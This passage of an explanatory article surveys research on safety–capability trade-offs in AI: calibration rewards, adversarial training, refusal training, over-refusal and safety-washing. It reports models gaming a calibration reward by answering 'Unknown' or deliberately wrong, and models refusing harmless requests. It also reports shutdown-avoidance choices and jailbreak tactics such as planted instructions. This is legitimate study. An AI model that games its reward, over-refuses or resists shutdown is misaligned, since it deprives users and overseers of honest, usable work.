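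One round of training had therefore improved one part of truthfulness, harmed another and left exam performance unchanged. A developer who compared only exam scores and TruthfulQA would have missed the harm. OpenAI did not report which step of post-training caused it, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* comes closer to isolating the step. It compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further to imitate good answers, and a version then trained on people's preferences with direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

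*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to start out calibrated. Pretraining rewards a model for putting the right probability on each piece of text. If raising or lowering a whole set of those probabilities together would improve the predictions, training has not yet reached its optimum and will tend to make that change. Rewarding preferred or correct answers does not push a model toward calibration in this way.

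Overconfidence can also arise without human feedback. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward only for correct mathematics answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy rose too, but by less, so the model became more overconfident.

Some of the damage to calibration can be reversed without retraining. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes using a small pretrained model to adjust the confidence of a post-trained one. This correction cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. It takes developers little effort, but it helps only if someone looks at the corrected confidence figure.

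### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The kind of calibration base models have does not stop them from hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech show that a base model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. But a finished product doesn't have to make these errors. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be nearly useless, so the practical question is how often a capable model should decline to answer.

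Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests push developers to build models that never say "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 40% confident earns 0.4 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing never lowers its score, however small its chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

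Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) For the model that is 40% confident, guessing now has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, while abstaining still scores 0. For a model that is 80% confident, the expected score from guessing is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

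Exams have used such penalties for decades. The proposal is new in stating the penalty openly and building it into tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because separate hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. The researchers repeated the case in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy-based tests inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing. The abstract, reproduced by Synapse Social, calls the proposed tests "open rubric" evaluations.

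The arithmetic is sound, but it is an argument about incentives. It doesn't measure how much hallucination the tests cause, and OpenAI's own summary concedes that evaluations do not cause hallucinations directly. They influence what developers train for. OpenAI does offer a telling comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are its figures, and the rest follow from them:

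| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Both rates are low enough that, with a penalty of 1 point or more per error, each model would have scored higher by declining every question. The table illustrates the grading problem, but it does not show the effect of any one change in training, because the models differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

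### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues tested such a change directly. They asked a model to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence, q. The usual reward for this kind of training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a Brier term:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward therefore rises with accuracy. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model can't do better by giving one than by making a real attempt.

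The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They separately trained the base model on mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same base model with the ordinary reward.

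| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with Brier term | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, three mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five unfamiliar tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

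This is a stricter baseline than most experiments on RLHF used, because both models were trained for accuracy and only one had the calibration method. The alignment tax is small, ranging from 1.6 points to −2.3 points, and its sign depends on the task. The gain in calibration is large throughout. On the unfamiliar tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than the base model's, while the Brier term made it better. An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still a substantial error, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

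The calibrated model also needed more computation. On HotpotQA it wrote 249 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, mostly because it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis it needed 113 tokens and still reached an ECE of 0.09, so a developer could get most of the benefit with about a quarter more text. Another variant, which first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty, had the best calibration after mathematics training but scored only 43.8% on unfamiliar tests. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation step made it forget other skills.

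### How the weighting creates a tax

The guarantee against deliberate mistakes depends on how heavily the Brier term counts. If that term is multiplied by a weight k, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − k × p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. At a weight of 2, a question with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

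Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a similar modified version of HotpotQA and sorted the results by difficulty:

| Weight on the Brier term | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reward) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
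| 1 (Damani and colleagues' reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The relative loss was greatest on hard questions, and some responses late in training consisted only of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This might be an improvement for users who prefer no answer to a doubtful one. But the same weight reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, including easy ones that the ordinary model solved 53% of the time. It made hardly any difference on another set. The size of the loss therefore depended on both this weight in the reward and the training data.

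Ma and colleagues found that accuracy could fall even at the safe weight. They trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The excess of confidence over accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from 40.0% to 32.8%. On a set of recent programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. The average loss across five mathematics tests was only 0.9 points, and the calibrated model did slightly better on the easiest of them.

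Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, a training step that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, while calibration requires confidence to fall, so the two parts of the reward push the same weights in opposite directions. This is consistent with the guarantee above, which concerns the best possible outcome rather than how training reaches it. They therefore rewarded the reasoning for correctness and the confidence figure for calibration, and let each reward affect only its own part of the text. Accuracy on AIME returned to 41.6% and overconfidence stayed low, at 0.21. As with blending weights after RLHF, a better method removed most of what had looked like an inherent trade-off.

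*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this training learns only from confidence values the model produces during practice. If a model almost always writes 95%, there are few lower values to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and aims for better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for a small loss. The experiments by Damani, Tan and Ma and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effect on accuracy could differ in the largest commercial models.

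### Whether doubt sells

These results suggest that developers can make models much better calibrated with little or no loss of capability. Whether they will want to depends on how customers react to a model that expresses uncertainty.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their answers were more accurate. They appear to have copied fewer of its mistakes, though they still copied some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Because the study used a single session with a fictional product, it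 can't show which version people would have kept using.

Training on human approval may penalise expressions of doubt more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey of earlier work, reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. A developer who optimises for ratings could unintentionally train a model not to express useful doubt, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal helped to produce flattery.

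*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, takes the opposite view of the market and predicts a huge reward for whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up. This is a commentator's opinion, but it need not conflict with the evidence on raters. People may want fewer falsehoods and still dislike the refusals that prevent them, because they notice every "I don't know" but often discover a confident error only later, if ever.

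Calibration is probably most attractive to buyers who bear the losses from errors and can measure them. Under the penalty formula, a firm that loses three times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one should accept only answers above 75% confidence, while someone collecting ideas for a party might accept almost anything. A calibrated confidence figure lets each user set their own threshold and send questions that fall below it to a person. This makes the model more useful without making it more capable. A developer who sells to such firms has a commercial reason to invest in calibration, while one who competes on accuracy rankings or users' ratings has much less reason to.

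The safety gain from better calibration depends on how buyers use the model's confidence scores. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that better calibration may increase trust in outputs that can still be wrong. A firm that used to check every answer might stop checking those with 95% confidence. Even with perfect calibration, about 500 of every 10,000 such answers would be wrong, and the firm would no longer be checking them.

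## Experiments on robustness and refusal training

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can still fail on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers first studied robustness to such adversarial inputs closely in image classifiers, where improving it often reduced accuracy. Experiments on language models have since found both losses and gains in performance.

### Training against the worst case

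An image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training on such altered images. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on images x with labels y:

minimise over θ: E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

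minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by no more than a small amount. This is a minimax problem, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the training minimises. In practice, for each batch of images, the program searches for the changes that most increase the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. The search adds computation to every training step.

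In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images when training images were scarce. With full datasets, it lowered that accuracy, and stronger attacks during training lowered it further.

They also proved that for some kinds of data, no number of training examples can remove the conflict. Their artificial task has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues that are barely better than chance. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a number that averages 0.03 in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 hardly changes any one of them, but moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier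 is now almost always wrong. The strong clue is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't affect it. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p:

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

With p at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate in both cases. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary data by about 5 points here, because the classifier has to ignore information that is useful but easy to manipulate.

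Real photographs may contain similar clues. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On the paper's fitted curve, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about one-third the size of the change needed at 60%. But these classifiers differed in design, so the comparison can't show what adversarial training would do to any one of them.

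### When adversarial images raise accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, found a way to use adversarial images in training that raised accuracy on unaltered photographs instead of lowering it. When they trained a medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, only on adversarial images, its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. They suspected that accuracy fell because the two kinds of image have different statistics. Some of the network's layers rescale signals using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and a mixed batch gives values that suit neither kind.

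Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image but gives each its own rescaling layers. The two kinds share all the other weights, and the researchers discard the layers for adversarial images after training. AdvProp raised the accuracy of a larger network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, accuracy rose by 7 points. Networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 gained at least 0.6 points on ImageNet, while smaller ones gained at most 0.4. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that its re-implementation of AdvProp raised the accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, by 0.8 points.

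The AdvProp result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the two teams had different goals. Tsipras and colleagues measured how much accuracy on ordinary images a classifier loses when it is trained to resist attacks, and found that mixing ordinary images into the training did not remove the loss. Xie and colleagues used adversarial images as extra training data to improve recognition of ordinary ones. AdvProp is a clear case of a safety technique turned into a capability technique, but it is not evidence that a classifier can resist attacks without losing accuracy.

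Whether robustness training helps or hurts performance also depends on the task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that robust classifiers were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet but often did better after further training on other image tasks. This may be because robust classifiers rely on features closer to the ones people see, as Tsipras and colleagues had observed.

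Scale has improved robust classifiers, but they are still less accurate under attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. It labelled 83.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 71% when an attacker could make small changes to the pixels.

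### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Adversarial training requires the developer to specify what an attacker may do. This is feasible for small changes to pixels but harder for language models, because an attacker can rephrase a request, surround it with misleading context or plant instructions in a web page. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. Much safety training for language models instead teaches them to refuse harmful requests, however they are worded.

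In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what refusal training does to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Their main test model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained from a general Qwen model using examples of worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained it to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful questions, going through the set five times. In one dataset, the reasoning before each refusal was a single fixed sentence. In the other, drawn from a collection called SafeChain, the reasoning discussed each request at length.

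| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more harmful, so the safety training was partly repairing that damage. The short refusals eliminated nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model. The reasoned refusals lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is only three problems. The drops on the two larger tests are better evidence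 that safety training weakens reasoning.

Refusal training can make a model less capable without making it safer. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, training on the SafeChain refusals cut the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the same training lowered the score by only 1 point, and harmful answers fell modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The drop in score may have been small because another DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage.

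### Reinforcement learning and better data

Huang and colleagues used only imitation and cautioned that reinforcement learning might behave differently. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested this with a reward model that scored the reasoning as well as the answer. They compared reinforcement learning with imitating written responses to the same requests, taken from the STAR-1 dataset, and also tried imitation on SafeChain. Higher is better in every column.

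| Model and safety training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| Imitation, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
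| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| Imitation, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| Imitation, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest version of each model. It also raised or preserved every reasoning score except Qwen3-8B's on GPQA, which fell by 1.2 points. These changes are measured against a strict baseline, the same reasoning model just before safety training. But the largest gains are on AIME, which has few questions each year, so the table is better evidence that safety training did almost no harm to reasoning than that it helped.

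The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitating STAR-1 barely changed most reasoning scores, while imitating SafeChain lowered all of them and made Qwen3-8B less safe. Jia and colleagues went through SafeChain only once because more training on it badly damaged reasoning. Huang and colleagues had also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ten times as high as Jia and colleagues used for imitation. Much of the reasoning loss that *Safety Tax* reports may therefore come from its training data and settings.

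Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its effect on how uncertain the model is about its next word after words like "wait" and "hmm", where it often changes course. On harmful requests, reinforcement learning reduced this uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.09, so the model settled on a response sooner. On AIME problems, reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly, from 3.12 to 3.00, while imitation reduced it to 2.73. They conclude that imitation discourages a model from exploring different solutions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the imitation-trained model did no worse on AIME than the original. The experiments tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not include targeted attacks.

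### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Two methods from 2026 change the safety update itself. At each training step, the gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the reasoning gradient:

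new g_s = g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) × g_r

If a model has only two weights, and g_s is (3, −5) and g_r is (1, 1), their inner product is 3 − 5 = −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 2. The new safety gradient is then (3, −5) − (−2/2)(1, 1) = (4, −4), and its inner product with g_r is zero. A very small step along it still improves safety but leaves the reasoning loss unchanged.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction only when the two gradients conflict. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by a different team (Sun and colleagues), always applies it. If g_s were (3, 1), a step would improve both safety and reasoning. SAVeR² would leave that gradient unchanged, while constant projection would change it to (1, −1), and the step would no longer improve both.

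Constant projection is simple to add to existing training. The team estimates one protected direction for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, from about 200 examples each, and updates them every few steps. They applied two rounds of safety training to two models, with and without projection:

| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
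| Llama3.1-8B, resisting harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, resisting harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions, but Llama became somewhat less safe and Qwen's general knowledge fell a little further. Projection protects only the abilities the developer chooses. When the team protected helpfulness alone, factual accuracy stayed well below its original level. One round of training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, while mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

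*SAVeR²* combines projection with reinforcement learning and with practice on mathematics and programming. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's StrongREJECT score from 52 to 99, while the model's average on five capability tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, that average rose from 73.4 to 73.8. Removing the projection step from the 7-billion-parameter version lowered its MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and a score for the safety of its reasoning from about 78 to 69.

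The same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, although the paper describes the safety tax as effectively eliminated. The mathematical guarantee covers only very small steps. The steps used in actual training can still harm reasoning, and the upper limit on that harm grows with the square of the step size. The added practice problems also make it hard to tell how much the safety training alone would have harmed reasoning.

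*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. Earlier work it reviews found a better balance when safety examples contained shorter reasoning. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' result that one-sentence reasoning did the most damage, unless the damage came from the reasoning's fixed wording rather than its brevity.

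Conversely, training for a capability can damage good behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of using a small set of examples of good behaviour to prevent this. In one experiment, they taught a 2-billion-parameter model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model improved at arithmetic but began agreeing with users' wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine.

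Across the methods, Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between learning the task and keeping good behaviour. Simply mixing in the good examples did not reliably help. Projection gave the best balance in the arithmetic experiment, though results varied widely across six runs. In another experiment, a penalty for drifting from the original model was among the best methods. The task there was to give harmful medical advice without becoming harmful elsewhere, so that result is only weak evidence about the trade-off when a model learns a useful capability.

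### Longer reasoning as a defence

A model can also become more robust without further training, by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. Some attacks inserted misleading text into arithmetic problems, and others planted instructions in web pages. In many of these tests, the attackers' success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned more. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a rule at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three intermediate settings.

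More reasoning also improves answers to ordinary questions, but the extra computation makes every answer slower and more expensive. A developer may accept the added time and expense for the better answers alone and get the robustness as a side effect.

This defence worked poorly where the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could remove the harmful purpose from a request and ask for general information with both good and bad uses. Such attacks succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the grader's, since the model's rules may have allowed the answer. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but still needs someone to write the law. Attackers could also make a model more vulnerable by getting it to reason less.

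Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust too. But when attackers had access to the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. How well this defence works therefore depends partly on how the developer deploys the model.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning training made s1.1-32B more harmful. Jia and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with its reasoning mode on than off. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models.

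The likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply rules it has already learned. OpenAI had given its o1 models safety training, while s1.1-32B had learned to reason by training on examples of problem solving. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, and training on attacked data increased the benefit. Longer reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for safety training, though it can make that training more effective.

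### Adding good examples before safety training

Refusal training can damage a model's abilities because it takes place after the model has acquired them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an intervention earlier in training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which might help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources.

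The added text reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. A difference remained after both models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added text. Removing most text about AI from the training data had a smaller effect than adding text, reducing the share of bad choices from 45% to 31%.

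Scores on capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points on average, but the loss varied by test. When the documents were present throughout training, the score on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%, while the ability to follow instructions didn't change. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training limited the average loss to 2 points and preserved most of the benefit. Each condition had a single training run, so some of these differences could be chance. The models were also too weak to be tested on how they act in realistic situations. They instead chose the better of two written options, which is a much easier test of behaviour.

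### Over-refusal

Tests of mathematics and science don't measure over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Users notice this problem directly. Huang and colleagues give an example, perhaps unintentionally, by treating a question about the Spanish equivalent of the "f-word" as harmful. The model trained on short refusals declined to answer. The refusal counts as safer on their measure, but someone learning Spanish would consider it a fault.

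*SAVeR²* reports how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused harmless requests after each of several kinds of training. The requests came from three tests designed to trigger false refusals, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safety score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
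| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

In Jia and colleagues' tests, the STAR-1 dataset had little effect on this model's reasoning scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that the safety training had almost no downside, but the model would refuse users' borderline questions seven times as often. AIR-Bench, one of the safety tests in the same study, measures how often a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

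Training on harmless requests that only look dangerous cut SAVeR²'s false refusals by more than half but lowered safety by 3 points. The model still refused far more often than it had before any safety training. Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable when the same question could come from a curious person or a dangerous one.

### What produces a tax or a bonus

When safety training makes a model forget some of its capabilities, better training methods can reduce the loss. Blending model weights after RLHF did this. The largest losses followed repeated training on uniform refusals or on poorly matched data. Rewarding the model's own responses, choosing better examples, and using projection to remove conflicts between safety and capability all reduced these losses.

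Other losses in performance come from the safety goal itself. A classifier built to withstand attacks must ignore features that an attacker can manipulate, even if they help it classify ordinary images. A model that refuses ambiguous requests will turn away some people with good reasons for asking. More careful training can reduce such mistakes, but someone still has to decide how many harmless requests to refuse to stop a harmful one.

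The clearest capability gains came from methods that would improve a model even if nobody attacked it. AdvProp gave large networks more varied training examples, and longer reasoning gave language models more computation per answer. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt both, but neither protects much against an attacker who exploits ambiguous rules. That protection is more likely to require extra training, slower responses or more refusals, so developers have less reason to provide it unless customers or regulators ask for it.

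## Correlations across models and safety-washing

When scores on a safety test rise along with capability, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Critics call this safety-washing, a term they also use when a company exaggerates how much it cares about safety.

### Two meanings of the word

The complaint about exaggerated concern is older, and people in AI ethics were using the word by 2018. Adam Scholl's essay *Safetywashing* (2022) explains it by analogy with greenwashing. The oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. It spends little on the preserve but has spent many millions advertising it on television. An AI company might similarly publicise a safety team that has little power, or adopt whichever idea of safety is least inconvenient.

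A charge of safety-washing is hard to prove. Anyone can check an oil company's emissions, but researchers disagree about which approaches to AI safety work, and a company that works on unfashionable risks may be sincere.

Ren and colleagues use "safety-washing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, which doesn't require bad faith. They describe three ways it happens. Work by a well-known safety team is labeled safety research by default, companies under public pressure report whichever scores look good, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to attract grants.

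A company can do either kind of safety-washing without the other. One that worries a great deal about safety may still mistake a capability gain for a safety gain, and an indifferent one may publish accurate safety scores. Ren and colleagues collected test scores, which can provide evidence about mislabelled gains. Evidence about exaggerated concern has to come from a company's budgets and decisions.

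### How the method works

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test, such as mathematics problems or general knowledge questions. It rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more spread-out scores don't count for more.

Next they find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per test, for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) Tests that rise and fall together get the most weight. The weighted sum is the model's capabilities score:

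capabilities score = sum over tests of (weight × rescaled test score)

Finally, they rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

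This gives 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an example with four invented models, two capability tests and three safety tests. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
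| P | 20 | 50 | −1.40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | −1.21 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| R | 60 | 70 | 0.76 | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| S | 80 | 80 | 1.84 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Correlation with capabilities score | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

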